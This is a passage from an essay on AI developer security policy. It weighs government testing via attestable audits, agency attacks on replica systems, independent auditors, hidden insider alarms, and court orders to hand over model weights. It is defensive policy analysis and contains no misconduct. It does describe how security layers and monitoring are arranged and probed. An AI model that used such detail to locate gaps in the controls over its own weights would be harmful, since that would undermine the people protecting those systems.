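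Outside review could limit what a government obtains from its tests. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to test a model on protected hardware without handing the model over. The hardware creates a key and proves what program it is running. The developer checks the proof, encrypts the model with the key and sends it. The hardware runs the tests, publishes signed results and shuts down. An agency could use a similar system to test an unreleased model, and a court or legislative committee could check the signed record afterwards. The system would suit fixed tests better than open-ended probing for new ways around safeguards, and the agency might object to running secret tests on hardware it doesn't control.

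### Taking advice from a possible attacker

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only the government has the powers and capabilities that the highest security level requires, and that companies have too little reason to pay for it because much of the benefit goes to society. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says only that developers may need official help to vet staff, because private background checks are limited to records lawfully available to companies. At RAND's highest level, a developer may use only hardware that it makes itself or that highly reliable sources, such as the national security community, recommend. The agency that gives this help will learn how the defences work.

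The safest help a friendly government can give is advice that doesn't require access to the developer's systems. An agency can warn of an attack, publish a standard or explain how foreign spies recruit engineers while learning little about the developer. However, it can't find mistakes in the developer's network without access to it.

Time-limited access can find such mistakes. The agency's testers could use accounts that expire after two weeks to attack a replica containing a worthless model. The developer could then change its keys and settings, though the testers would still remember the design. In the earlier invented example, an agency that knew a way past four of the eight layers got through once in 16 attempts. If the developer rebuilt two of those four after the test, the agency would get through once in 64 attempts.

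Independent auditors can examine the real system and report only whether it meets a standard. They cost more, and the best ones are often former employees of the agencies. An auditor who needs a security clearance also depends on the government to keep it. Hiring two firms from different countries would reduce that dependence, but two more groups of people would then know about the defences.

A sensible combination is to accept the agency's warnings, let it attack a replica, and leave the real system to auditors. The developer should also keep a few alarms that neither the agency nor most of its own staff know about. RAND recommends hidden monitoring to catch insiders, and this would work equally well against former advisers. However, an agency that sees only a replica will miss some flaws that China could find, so a developer with weak basic security may reasonably give the agency more access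 for a while.

### A lawful order for the weights

No control described here lets a developer lawfully refuse a valid order for its weights. A company that can copy a model to its own data centres can also copy it for the government, and a court can order everyone who must approve the copy to do so. Destroying the weights after the order arrives would probably be a crime.

RAND has proposed sealed devices that could run and adjust a model but never output its weights. If the only copies of the weights were inside such devices, a developer could surrender the devices but couldn't provide the weights as a file. RAND knew of no working version in 2024, and a complete file would probably still exist wherever the developer trained the model. A government that had the devices could also use the model as much as it liked.

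The controls can still influence how a handover happens. An official would have to present the order to several people and leave a record, which makes an informal handover between friends much harder. The developer's lawyers would have time to ask a judge for conditions, such as delivery in protected hardware, a named purpose and a date for deletion. If the government later ignored those conditions, the developer would have no technical way to stop it and would have to go back to court.
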